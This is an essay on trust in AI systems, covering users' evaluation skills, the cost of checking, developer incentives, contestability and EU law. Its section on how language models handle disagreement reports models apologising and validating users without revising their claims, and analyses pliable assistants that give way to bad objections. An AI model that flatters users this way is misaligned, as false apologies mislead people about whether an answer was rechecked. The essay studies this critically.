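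The case for making users think first is plausible but less well supported. Trattner proposes an interface that shows the evidence and asks for the user's own judgement before it reveals the verdict, and sets out how to test whether this protects the user's later ability to interpret and evaluate, but the full test has not been done. An experiment by Liao and Sundar found that giving people a way to verify answers, whether or not they had to use it, lowered their trust in a misleading assistant. Because the experiment used a misleading assistant, it doesn't show whether the same step would have lowered trust in a good one.

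Prompts to reflect can also fail when users know too little to act on them. A novice who is told only to "consider whether this is right" may not know where to start. Fan reports a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues with 329 students, in which specific directions led to revisions far more often than prompts to reflect did, and a mixture of the two worked best.

### The same person on different tasks

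Users evaluate AI in different ways and can't be divided simply into those who are able to and those who aren't. In *Classifying Epistemic Relationships in Human-AI Interaction*, Yang and Ma (2025) interviewed 31 academics about their use of AI in research and teaching. They identified five types of relationship: instrumental reliance, contingent delegation, co-agency collaboration, authority displacement and epistemic abstention (keeping AI out of one's thinking altogether). The types differ in how far people trust the AI, how they assess its outputs and what standing they keep as knowers. The study also found that these roles shift with the context.

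A historian, for instance, might spot a bad summary of a book in her own field at once, but have to take a chatbot's statistical code on faith. If she let the chatbot write all her statistical code for five years, she might become worse at judging statistics but remain as good as ever at judging summaries. Interviews can't establish such a decline, since they record what people say about their habits, not how well they judge. But they suggest that the question of whether AI makes people worse at evaluating is too general to have one answer.

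People may also find it hard to tell which of their abilities are declining. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people performed systematically better with AI than they later did alone, so anyone who judged their own skill by the assisted results would have overrated it. In a board-game experiment in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with AI finished the assisted round with more discs than players without it (27.3 against 21.5) and rated their own performance higher. The players who did better with AI tended to do worse without it. This may be because weaker players relied on AI more, but whatever the reason, a good assisted score did not indicate ability.

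In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed the daily lives of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Many said that AI made them more capable, and some also worried that it was making them less capable. One man caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head.

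Errors rarely put these people off. A medical student whose chatbot had invented a key figure in some investment advice said that his trust could not be broken because he had never had any. He relied on the chatbot without trusting it, which is coherent as long as he checks its answers. He noticed the invention only after a long exchange.

### When losing a skill does no harm

Someone might reply that none of this matters if the tool is dependable. Few people can still work out a square root by hand, and calculators have not made them worse at anything they need to do. If the assistant assesses moles better than any general practitioner, the doctor's declining skill at assessing them may be no greater loss.

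The reply is right in some cases, and a little arithmetic shows which. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of those errors that the user catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrules. Her checking changes the accuracy of the final decisions by

e × h − (1 − e) × f

For the dermatology-trained colleague, e is 0.06, h is two thirds and f is zero, which gives her usual gain of 4 correct decisions in every 100. If the assistant erred only once in 1,000 cases, even perfect detection would add just 1 correct decision in 1,000, and a doctor who overruled 2 correct recommendations in 1,000 would do more harm than good. As the assistant improves, the value of the skill in detecting its errors shrinks and may become negative. Using the skill also takes time. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity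 in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that when a person and an AI together do better than either alone, we should ask what it takes to achieve the improvement, because it may depend on constant monitoring by the person.

But e can change. Suppose an update raises it from 1 in 1,000 to 6 in 100. The colleague's skill becomes useful again, and a doctor who lost hers while e was low can't recover it by reading a notice. The user can change too. Ferrario and colleagues treat the past success of a person and an AI working together as evidence that the pair is reliable. If the person's skill has since declined, that record no longer describes the current pair, even if the software is the same.

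Losing the ability to evaluate is harmless if three conditions hold. First, the tool must be accurate enough on the cases the user will meet that the user's checking would no longer improve the result. Second, someone else must be able to detect when that stops being true and act before people are harmed. Third, the user must be able to manage without the tool, or wait, when it is unavailable. Calculators easily meet these conditions, as do the laboratory machines behind most blood tests. A diagnostic assistant might meet them for common moles if the manufacturer or the hospital keeps testing it on cases like those the practice sees.

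The condition covers evaluating much better than interpreting. However accurate the assistant becomes, the doctor still has to know what "low risk" means before she tells a patient to go home. Somebody also has to keep the skill of evaluating, even if she doesn't. A pathologist can check the assistant's answer about a suspicious mole by examining a biopsy, but there is no comparable test for many of the questions people ask a chatbot, such as those about a contract or a historical claim. The only check on those answers is the judgement of people who still know the subject.

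## How much checking trust needs and how much it can bear

If the doctor has kept her skills and still examines every mole herself before accepting the assistant's recommendation, a colleague might reasonably say that she doesn't trust it. This is awkward for the relational account, on which the assistant deserves her trust only if she can interpret, evaluate and contest its recommendations. If trusting means not checking, a user who trusts a system has stopped doing what was supposed to justify her trust.

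### Trust as leaving off precautions

Baier called trust "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", even when the roots are healthy. Keren quotes this remark in *Trust and Belief* and offers a theory that helps explain it. A shop owner going out on an errand leaves an employee alone with a full till and turns on a security camera to watch him. Keren denies that she trusts him not to steal, even if she sincerely believes that he is honest and regards the camera as a mere precaution.

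Keren's explanation uses Joseph Raz's idea of a preemptive reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A command from a legitimate authority, for example, is supposed to stop people from acting on their own view of the pros and cons. Keren argues that someone who trusts a person sees herself as having a preemptive reason against taking precautions. When we trust what a speaker tells us, the main precaution we give up is weighing the other evidence. A speaker who says "take my word for it" therefore can't complain afterwards that we failed to consider everything else we knew, although someone who merely gave us a good piece of evidence could.

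The theory also explains why two people can't knowingly take each other's word for the same thing. If two doctors each examine a patient and then compare notes, their agreement makes both more confident. But if each has adopted the other's diagnosis, neither can go on believing it once they find out, because nobody has weighed any evidence. Something similar could happen with the diagnostic assistant if the manufacturer retrained it on the diagnoses that doctors record, and the doctors recorded whatever it recommended. The records would then seem to confirm the recommendations, although nobody had looked properly at the moles.

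Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* extends the idea to objects. On this account, to trust something is to have "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do what we rely on it to do. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept that the thing will perform and to deflect questions about whether it will. A novice climber who hangs from a rope while silently going over the evidence that ropes don't break is relying on the rope but does not yet trust it. One training method has climbers fall onto the rope repeatedly until they are bored and can then think about the climb.

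Nguyen once survived a head-on collision with a driver who had lost control. Afterwards, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of them, but could not stop worrying about what they might do. Relying on other drivers and thinking well of them was not enough for trust.

Nguyen does not claim that this is the only kind of trust, but thinks we could hardly manage without it because our attention is limited. Nguyen also offers an answer to Baier's test, suggesting that people feel betrayed by a failing memory or an erratic phone because they had made it part of how they think and act, whereas a collapsing bookshelf only annoys them. For the doctor with a full waiting room, the practical benefit is time, since an assistant saves her very little of it if she has to work out every recommendation again herself.

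### Explanations as a way of checking

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, apply this way of thinking to medical AI. In the fullest kind of trust they describe, a physician believes that a system is trustworthy and for that reason relies on it with little or no monitoring. They distinguish four types of physician:

| | Little monitoring | Much monitoring |
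|---|---|---|
| **Well-founded belief that the system is trustworthy** | A trained user who has learned its pattern of errors | A careful user who finds it useful but fallible |
| **No such belief** | An enthusiast who likes the interface or has heard colleagues praise it | A sceptic who is new to the job and has never used the system |

Only the trained user has the fullest kind of justified trust. The enthusiast behaves the same way, so an observer can't tell whose trust is justified by watching how often physicians check a system.

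Ferrario and Loi question the common claim that explanations increase trust in AI. They argue that an explanation does so, in the sense that matters, only if it justifies the belief that the system is trustworthy and thereby leads the user to monitor it less. They doubt that explanations do either. Explaining an output doesn't make the algorithm more reliable, and testers can measure its reliability without any explanations. A physician who reads an explanation to decide whether to accept a recommendation is monitoring the system. So explanations are mainly useful to people who don't fully trust the system.

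Explanations may still help the patient's trust. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about a skin lesion but knows that the AI is usually more accurate than doctors with similar experience. An explanation shows that the pixels that most influenced the AI are far from the lesion, so the dermatologist overrules the AI. The patient trusts the dermatologist and the AI as a pair, and the pair is more reliable because the dermatologist checked. Ferrario and Loi conclude that the public can trust AI only if it can trust at least some users not to trust the AI completely.

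This answers part of the objection. When a professional uses AI on someone else's behalf, there are two relations of trust, and checking in one can support the other. But the doctor's checking helps the patient only if it catches errors. Ferrario and Loi treat explainability as a reasonable proxy for the reliability of the pair, because large-scale test data about pairs is hard to get. That seems optimistic given Fan and colleagues' experiment, in which people who relied on explanations could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

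### Keeping the ability to question

Another possible reply is that the relational account only requires users to be able to question a system, whether or not they do. A user can have that ability and still trust the system completely, just as a passenger who can swim may completely trust the ferry.

Nguyen's account allows for this. The unquestioning attitude is a disposition, and strong enough reasons can override it without destroying it. Someone who trusts a friend about films can doubt one claim about the cast of *Late Spring* and still accept the next thing the friend says. Nguyen also describes a memory researcher who studies how fallible memory is in general, her own included, but acts without hesitation on her memory of when her medical appointment is. In the same way, the doctor who uses the assistant could read an audit of it every few months and still accept today's recommendation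 without a second thought.

Trust also comes in degrees. For Keren, how much we trust someone depends partly on how strong a reason we see not to take precautions. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes levels of trust that depend on how much monitoring a user does and what she expects to gain. The shop owner who has an accountant examine the books once a year probably trusts her employee more than the owner with the camera does. An employee may resent the camera and become less loyal, a risk that doesn't arise when a user audits a diagnostic assistant.

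Psychologists and philosophers call the attitude the doctor needs epistemic vigilance. Sperber and colleagues, in their 2010 paper *Epistemic Vigilance*, contrast it with blind trust, not with trust itself. They compare it to walking down a busy street, where people trust one another not to collide but keep a slight, mostly unconscious watch for anyone careless or aggressive. *Caveat Usor* applies the idea to AI. It accepts that we can trust AI systems in Nguyen's sense but argues that we should never trust them blindly, however well designed they are, because we can always be wrong in judging a system trustworthy. A vigilant user is ready to suspend her unquestioning attitude for a while if signs of malfunction appear, but she does not actively look for them, since that would be incompatible with trusting.

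I think this defeats the claim that nobody can trust a system while remaining able to question it. But this kind of vigilance depends on signs that something is wrong. A careless pedestrian is visible from some way off, while a wrong diagnosis after an update may look exactly like a right one. Nguyen shares this worry, noting that the basic workings of Google Search could change without users noticing, which would change part of how they think. Nguyen therefore advises people to take care over which technologies they let into their lives, but care at the time of adoption doesn't protect them against a later update. Someone has to look for errors even when nothing seems wrong, and the objection is right that whoever does so is not trusting the system at that moment, as *Caveat Usor* defines trust.

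### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything, so it helps to know when a check is worthwhile. As before, e is the share of recommendations that are wrong and h the share of errors that a check catches. Let L be the average loss from an uncaught error and k the cost of a check. If we ignore the risk that the checker will overrule correct recommendations, a check pays on average when

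e × h × L > k

Suppose an uncaught error costs £600 on average and a check uses £10 of a doctor's time. The doctor's dermatology-trained colleague catches two errors in three. If the assistant is wrong 6% of the time, each of the colleague's checks is worth 0.06 × 2/3 × £600, or £24, so she should check. If the assistant is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a check is worth only 40p, so she shouldn't. She breaks even at an error rate of 2.5%. A doctor who never catches an error shouldn't check at any error rate, though she might ask her colleague to check instead.

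To apply this rule, however, the colleague has to know the error rate, and she learns it mainly by checking. Suppose she sensibly stops checking when the rate is 1 in 1,000, and an update then raises it to 6%. Under the rule she should start again, but she has no way of noticing the change because she no longer checks. Checking can also reveal that the error rate has changed, a benefit the rule leaves out. This is a reason to keep checking some cases even when no single check seems worth £10.

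She should choose those cases at random. If she checks only the recommendations that look odd, she learns little about the errors that look normal. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that 59 randomly chosen recommendations are all correct is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So 59 random checks without an error rule out an error rate of 5% or more with about 95% confidence. Ruling out lower rates takes many more checks, as does using a checker who misses some errors:

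| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed if the checker catches every error | Checks needed if the checker catches two in three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 89 |
| 1% | 299 | 448 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,493 |

For a checker who catches nothing, no number of checks is enough.

A single user would struggle to do this much checking. If the doctor sees five doubtful moles a week and the manufacturer updates the assistant every four months, she sees about 85 between updates. Even if she caught every error, she would have to check 59 of them to rule out an error rate of 5%, then start again with the next version. In a group of two hundred doctors, fewer than a third would need to check one mole each. The group would also need separate samples for any kinds of patient it was worried about, since 59 checks on mostly pale skin reveal little about dark skin. Sharing the work makes checking practical, but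 most of the doctors would then be relying on other people's checks.

### What users' checks do to developers

Checking also gives developers a reason to behave well. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, study this with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy those who are doing well. They treat trust as reduced monitoring. In their model, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds, and the developer supplies either a safe system or an unsafe one throughout. The user follows one of five strategies:

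- Always adopt the system and never check it.
- Never adopt it.
- Check every round, and adopt the system only if it was safe in the round before.
- Begin in the same way, but after three safe rounds in a row, keep adopting it and check only a quarter of the time.
- Begin in the same way, but after three unsafe rounds in a row, give up on it and check only a quarter of the time.

In the main simulations, the user gains 4 points a round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The developer gains 4 points when the user adopts the system, but loses 0.5 for making it safe or 0.1 as a penalty for leaving it unsafe. If the user never checks, the developer earns 3.9 points a round from an unsafe system and 3.5 from a safe one. If she checks from the start, she stops using an unsafe system after the first round, and its developer averages 0.39 points a round. Checking therefore makes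 safety earn the developer more, which the penalty alone is too small to do. A user who relaxes her checking after three safe rounds loses less than half as many points to checking as one who never relaxes.

The outcome depends heavily on how many points a user loses by checking. When the loss was small, developers soon all supplied safe systems. When each check took 0.5 points, the simulation cycled. Users stopped checking because the systems were safe, developers began to cut corners because nobody was checking, and more watchful users then took over again. When each check took 1 point, most users at first adopted the systems without checking, developers exploited them, and users eventually abandoned the technology.

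Bashir and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 100 developers who learned from their own experience instead of copying others. Developers then kept supplying safe systems at higher checking costs, because some users kept checking. At a cost of 2 points, half the value of a safe system, users abandoned the strategies of checking at first and relaxing later, and developers turned to unsafe systems. But when users and developers tried random strategies more often, 56% of developers still supplied safe systems at that cost.

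Bashir and colleagues conclude that neither regulation alone nor blind trust is enough, but their mathematics supports regulation somewhat more than this suggests. If the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, a population is stable when every developer is safe and no user ever checks. The strategies in which users check less after good or bad experience affect which stable outcome a population reaches, and how quickly, but not which outcomes are possible. However, the penalty in the model applies to unsafe developers even when their users never check, so someone else must be detecting them. The model therefore supports the view that someone has to check, but not that every user does.

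The model also doesn't cover the doctor's main worry, that a developer could win a user's trust with three safe rounds and then release a worse version in the fourth. Developers in the model can't do this, so once a user has come to trust a safe system, their occasional checks never find anything. In the model, a check always reveals whether the system is safe. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they left out hidden incidents and differences in how well users can monitor. Both would probably make safety harder to sustain, because an unsafe developer could keep more of its customers.

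### Users who cannot evaluate at all

Some users can't detect errors, however little effort checking takes. Most patients can't detect their doctors' errors, and most doctors can't detect errors in the statistics behind the studies they read. Nguyen points out that a doctor who relies on a medical journal also relies on its reviewers, on the statisticians who devised its authors' methods and on the engineers who built their instruments, usually without knowing who any of them are.

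The philosopher John Hardwig, whom Nguyen cites, argued in the 1980s and 1990s that such dependence can be rational. A layperson can have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, even if she doesn't know what those reasons are and couldn't assess them if she did. Thinking the matter through for herself may make her more likely to be wrong. If Hardwig is right, a relational account cannot require every user to be able to judge the grounds for every output, though it can still require users to have some reason for choosing one expert over another.

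Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how users should treat AI systems that are much better placed than they are to know about some subject. One answer, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that the user should replace her own reasons with the system's verdict, because weighing the two together would tend to make her less accurate. This resembles Keren's view of trust. Suppose the assistant judges 94 moles in 100 correctly and the doctor, working alone, judges 80 correctly. If there are only two possible answers and the assistant's errors are independent of the doctor's, the assistant is right in about four out of five of their disagreements, so a doctor with nothing else to go on should always side with it.

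Lange rejects preemptionism nonetheless. People may wrongly assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered everything they know. Systems that influence what people read and believe may also make their own mistakes harder to recognise. And a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no reasoning left to fall back on. (That fits an image classifier better than a chatbot, which will offer reasons for almost anything, though not always the ones that produced its answer.) Lange proposes that users should treat the output as one weighty reason among others. In practice, the user should defer unless one of four conditions holds:

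1. The question lies outside the area for which someone has validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Since the user defers in all other cases, this view is closer to preemptionism with exceptions than the talk of weighing reasons suggests. That makes it more useful to someone who can't evaluate the output, because none of the four conditions requires her to. A patient who knows nothing about dermatology can find out that the assistant was tested only on adults, or that a specialist disagrees with it. She may know that her mole bled last week and that nobody entered this in her history. She can't judge whether the recommendation is sound, but she can have good reason to ask someone to look again. For the first three conditions,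 though, she depends on other people to test the system and publish what they find. In 2025, Lange thought few systems met the standard for deference, and that narrow, clinically validated systems for medical imaging came closest.

### A proof checked by computer

In November 2026, mathematicians accepted an AI-found proof that hardly anyone could have evaluated by reading. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported the result that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish and might still not understand it.

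Alpöge released the proof on 20 November. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed this with separate computer checks. He also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

Lean accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from what the proof has already established. The step can come from a great mathematician, a language model or a random number generator. People still have to make sure that the theorem, as written in Lean, is the Riemann hypothesis, and that the checking program works properly. Specialists can check the theorem by reading its statement and definitions, which are a tiny part of the whole, and independent checks help confirm that the program works.

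The case supports the system-centred view in one important respect. The proof is correct whoever reads it, and a schoolteacher who has heard about the checks can be justified in believing the theorem without following any of the argument. If trustworthiness required each user to be able to inspect an output's basis, almost nobody would be entitled to accept this proof, and that can't be right. Karnatak and colleagues can avoid this conclusion only through their concession that audits may sometimes replace direct access.

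But the case gives little support to the idea that people should accept an AI's outputs because the AI itself is trustworthy. Nobody had to establish how reliable Claude was before believing the theorem, and the certificate is not evidence that the next thing Claude says is correct. People accepted the proof because others could run it through a checker and dispute the definitions if they found a mistake. This meets the requirements of the relational account, except that a community and its software evaluated the proof on behalf of individual users. In Keren's and Ferrario and Loi's sense, the mathematicians who waited for the checks didn't trust Claude, since they accepted its work only after a complete inspection. Most of them do trust Lean in Nguyen's sense, much as an experienced climber trusts a rope after many falls.

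The doctor has no such checker. The rules of valid proof are explicit enough for a program to apply, but no comparable rules determine whether a mole is harmless. Her closest equivalent is a biopsy, which she orders only when she or the assistant already suspects the mole. If the assistant wrongly calls a melanoma harmless and she agrees, she won't order one.

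## Contesting an output and who answers

Suppose the assistant calls a melanoma harmless, the doctor agrees, and the patient comes back a month later because the mole has started to bleed. The patient now has reason to think the recommendation was wrong. As part of epistemic access, Karnatak and colleagues require that she be able to challenge it and have the challenge decided on its merits.

### Where a challenge can fail

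For a challenge to an output to succeed, someone must notice a possible error and have both a channel for objecting and the standing to use it. Somebody must then assess the objection. Finally, either the output or the system must change, or the people responsible must give good reasons for changing neither.

If the assistant refers a healthy patient, a biopsy reveals the mistake within weeks. If it sends home someone with melanoma, nobody may find out for a year, and the patient may not know that software played any part. A manufacturer that learned about errors mainly from complaints would therefore hear far more about needless referrals than about missed melanomas. It might then make the assistant refer fewer people, and so miss more melanomas.

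A patient who does notice may have nowhere to take her objection. The assistant's "disagree" button is on the doctor's screen. The practice will hear her complaint but can't alter the software, and the manufacturer, which can, has a contract with the practice, not with her. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, imagines her grandmother renewing a passport through an AI agent. The grandmother would need, among other things, a workable way to challenge a rejection, a workable way to get a mistake corrected, and an office that is responsible for the process. A company can easily provide one of these without the others, for example by putting up a complaints form but giving nobody the power to act on the complaints.

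Assessment can fail even with a reviewer. If the manufacturer runs the photograph through the same model again, it will probably get the same answer, and a human reviewer who sees that answer first may simply confirm it. The reviewer may also check the wrong thing. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a design study of public AI that people can dispute, mentions a distinction between explanations and justifications. An explanation might be that the smooth border of the patient's mole lowered its risk score. A justification would have to show that a smooth border was reason enough to send her home when she had said the mole was growing. A reviewer who confirms only that the software worked as designed has not considered her objection.

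Even a successful challenge may change little. The practice can refer this patient the same afternoon, but the next patient with a similar mole will get the same wrong answer unless the manufacturer corrects the system, and a later update could bring the error back. A challenge can also work without changing anything. If a biopsy shows that the mole was harmless, the right response is to defend the recommendation and explain why.

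An error is corrected only if the challenge gets through every step. If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, about 41% of errors (0.8⁴) are corrected. A small number of upheld complaints is therefore poor evidence that a system makes few mistakes.

### Building a system that people can challenge

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) summarises a framework that Alfrink developed with three co-authors for keeping AI systems open to human intervention throughout their lifecycle. The framework distinguishes the "human controller", here the doctor, from the "decision subject", here the patient. This distinction is a useful correction to much of the debate about trust, which focuses on whether the doctor can check a recommendation, even though the patient suffers if it is wrong.

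The framework has five features: safeguards built in by developers, interactive controls that let controllers intervene before a decision is final, explanations for decision subjects, a way for those subjects to request intervention, and tools for third parties to scrutinise the system. It also includes six development practices. The measures listed in Alfrink (2022) include oversight by trusted third parties and feedback from corrections and appeals, so that disagreement improves the system as well as settling the individual case.

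That last measure deals with the problem of the next patient, at least in principle. But *Contestable Camera Cars* notes that nobody had validated the framework, and that it lacked the guidance and examples practitioners would need. According to Collins in *The Right to Contestation*, contestability was an afterthought in many existing decision systems. It is hard to add later. If the assistant has been updated three times since the patient's visit and nobody kept the version that assessed her mole, a reviewer can't even reproduce the recommendation she is disputing.

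### What EU law gives affected people

In the EU, the strongest rights to challenge a decision come from the GDPR, the general data protection law. When a decision with legal or similarly serious effects rests solely on automated processing, the person affected can generally contest it, state her view and ask for a human to intervene. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, describes how the EU's Court of Justice has strengthened these rights. An algorithm had rated a woman as too unreliable financially for a phone contract, and Dun & Bradstreet Austria refused to explain why, partly on grounds of trade secrecy. The court held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of such decisions, with enough detail to let them use their other rights.

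None of this helps the patient much, because a doctor made the decision about her mole. Article 86 of the AI Act does cover decisions that people make with an AI system's help. It gives an affected person the right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, consolidated text). The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system, rather than the company that built it, must provide the explanation.

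However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A mole-checking assistant is more likely to count as high-risk because it is a medical device, and the Act deals with medical devices in a different annex. The patient may therefore have no rights under Article 86 either. In that case, she would have to rely on the ordinary law on medical complaints and negligence.

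Applicants for jobs and loans are better placed, though by less than the Act's timetable suggests. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, including those for classifying a system as high-risk, to 2 December 2027, but did not postpone Article 86. The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that bought its scoring system this year could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86. The courts may not accept that argument, but it is a plausible reading of the text.

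Article 86 also gives no right to have anyone reconsider the decision. BEUC wants explanations to be good enough to support a complaint to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, and warns that Article 86 could otherwise become a formality. Even then, the authority considers whether someone has broken the Act, and a decision can be wrong even when no one has.

The GDPR may change too. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that it had agreed its position on amendments (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). One aim is to simplify how organisations respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The effect would depend largely on who decides that a request is excessive, since people often have to ask before they get an explanation. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament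 agrees its own position, so the existing rights still apply.

### How language models respond to disagreement

Most people who disagree with a chatbot don't file a complaint. They tell the chatbot. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied what happens next. They distinguish six kinds of challenge:

| Challenge | What the user disputes | Example |
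|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | The truth of the claim | "That's completely false." |
| Evidence or source | The grounds for it | "That's baseless." |
| Competence | The model's knowledge or ability | "Your reasoning is flawed." |
| Established knowledge | Its fit with accepted views | "That contradicts standard interpretations." |
| Role | The model's right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." |
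| Accountability | The harm it might do | "That advice could cause real harm." |

They put 210 questions on seven subjects, including health and law, to 14 models, ranging from small open models to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, two of the leading models in early 2026. They then gave each model suitable challenges to its own answers in mild, medium and strong wording, which produced 32,340 replies. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 14 models, classified every reply, including its own, by whether the original claim survived, where the reply placed authority (with the model, the user or an outside expert), how it treated the user socially, and what support it offered.

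The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. Yet 85% of replies validated the user, for example by apologising or granting that the user had a point, and only 2.3% openly pushed back. About a third contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the model had not changed its claim. When challenged, one model that had correctly dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1989 told the user "You are right!", repeated the date, and apologised for the error.

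An apology is a poor sign that a model has changed its answer. Stronger wording raised the share of replies with an apology from 22.5% to 42.4%, without a corresponding rise in revised claims. A user who mistakes the apology for a correction may trust the answer more because it seems to have passed a second check.

Models dropped a claim in 0.8% to 40% of replies, with GPT-5.2 the lowest and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model the highest. GPT-5.2 may have had an advantage because it had helped write the questions. The differences did not follow capability. When users said the advice could cause harm, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim about 20 percentage points more often than usual, while GPT-5.2 kept its claim about 25 points less often.

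On requests for advice, 28% of replies passed authority to someone else, rising to 57% for health advice. This is often sensible, since a person with a bleeding mole should see a doctor, but it is less useful when the user is a doctor. Models also responded differently to two kinds of challenge, neither of which gave any reason to think the advice was wrong. Disputing the evidence for a piece of advice made models keep it 9 points more often than average, while telling them they were not qualified made them keep it 7 points less often.

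The same was true of all the challenges in the study, because Alnasser and colleagues used set phrases whether or not the answer was right. They estimate that about 96% of the initial answers to factual questions were correct, so the models were usually right to stand by them. They did not do a comparable check on the advice. The study shows how models react to pressure, but not how they would react to someone who produced a biopsy result. The figures for softened claims are less certain than the rest, since human coders often disagreed about how far a claim had changed.

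### Why giving way is not the same as being contestable

An assistant that readily withdraws its answers may not be easy to contest, as an invented example shows. Suppose two assistants each give a doctor 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the doctor challenges every one. Both retract 90% of their wrong answers, but the pliable assistant also retracts 80% of its right answers, while the discerning one retracts only 10%.

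| | Pliable assistant | Discerning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers retracted | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Right answers retracted | 720 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Chance of error after a retraction | 11% | 50% |
| Chance of error if the answer stands | 5% | 1% |

Before any challenge, a recommendation had a 10% chance of being wrong. A retraction by the pliable assistant raises that chance only to 11%, so the doctor learns almost nothing from the retraction. Testers who counted only how often each assistant retracted its wrong recommendations would rate the two equally.

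A retraction also doesn't show that the other answer is right. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the doctor switches to the other one whenever the assistant retracts. With the pliable assistant, she ends up right 270 times in 1,000. With the discerning assistant, she is right 900 times, the same as if she had never challenged it. The discerning assistant's retractions are valuable because she can use them to decide which cases to check further. If she sends every retracted case to a colleague who is always right, she reaches 990 correct decisions with either assistant, but the colleague has to examine 810 moles with the pliable assistant and 180 with the discerning one.

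In practice, she would challenge only the recommendations she already doubted. If she had put the chance of error at 30%, a retraction by the pliable assistant would raise it to 33%, and one by the discerning assistant to 79%. So her own judgement helps, but a retraction from an assistant that yields to everyone still gives her little evidence of an error.

A contestable system has to revise its output in response to good objections but not bad ones. Users may not reward this, since people who received flattering answers tended to trust the AI more. A developer that trained its assistant to please people who complain could end up with one that gives in to bad objections too, and advertise it as open to challenge.

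Even the discerning assistant judges objections to its own work, and if it retracts an error in one conversation, it can normally still make the same error with the next patient. Someone outside the conversation has to be able to find the error and correct the system.

### Whether an AI system can answer for itself

If the patient turns out to be right, she will want someone to answer for what happened. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Pepijn Al argues that trust belongs with those who can respond to it and be held responsible. The argument builds on work by Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, who ask what need the concept of trust serves, much as Craig does for knowledge. On this view, a patient can risk depending on her doctor partly because the doctor knows that she depends on her and treats this as a reason to take care. This also suggests a reply to the objection that many people do feel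 trust in AI. They may well feel it, but the feeling doesn't protect them if nothing responds to it.

Pepijn Al's claim that AI systems cannot respond to trust dates from early 2023 and is limited to narrow AI. Many assistants now remember what users tell them and adapt to it. Suppose the doctor tells such an assistant that she relies on it to assess growing moles and that it has just missed one. The assistant stores this and from then on asks about growth before giving a recommendation. It has changed its behaviour because of what she said about her reliance, which a thermostat cannot do. Al's claim is harder to defend for such an assistant, unless responding to trust requires caring about the person who trusts.

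The claim about responsibility is easier to defend. An assistant that keeps a record of its error still cannot compensate the patient or lose a licence. If that record is tied to one doctor's account, the correction protects only that doctor's patients. Updates also mean that the version that missed the melanoma in March may no longer be in use by June. The manufacturer and the practice are still there, which is partly why it makes sense to hold them responsible.

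A manufacturer that "punishes" a system by retraining it or switching it off is doing something closer to repairing a faulty machine than to getting an answer from a wrongdoer. None of this proves that no AI system could ever be responsible for what it does, and a future agent with lasting commitments and property of its own would be a harder case. For the systems people use now, *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) urges caution because treating AI as morally responsible obscures what its developers owe and may help them avoid accountability. It argues that an AI system can cause harm but that the developers bear the ethical responsibility. This view assigns too little responsibility to everyone else. A hospital that used the assistant on children after the manufacturer had warned against it, for example, could hardly blame the developers.

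### Trusting a network, or trusting the developer

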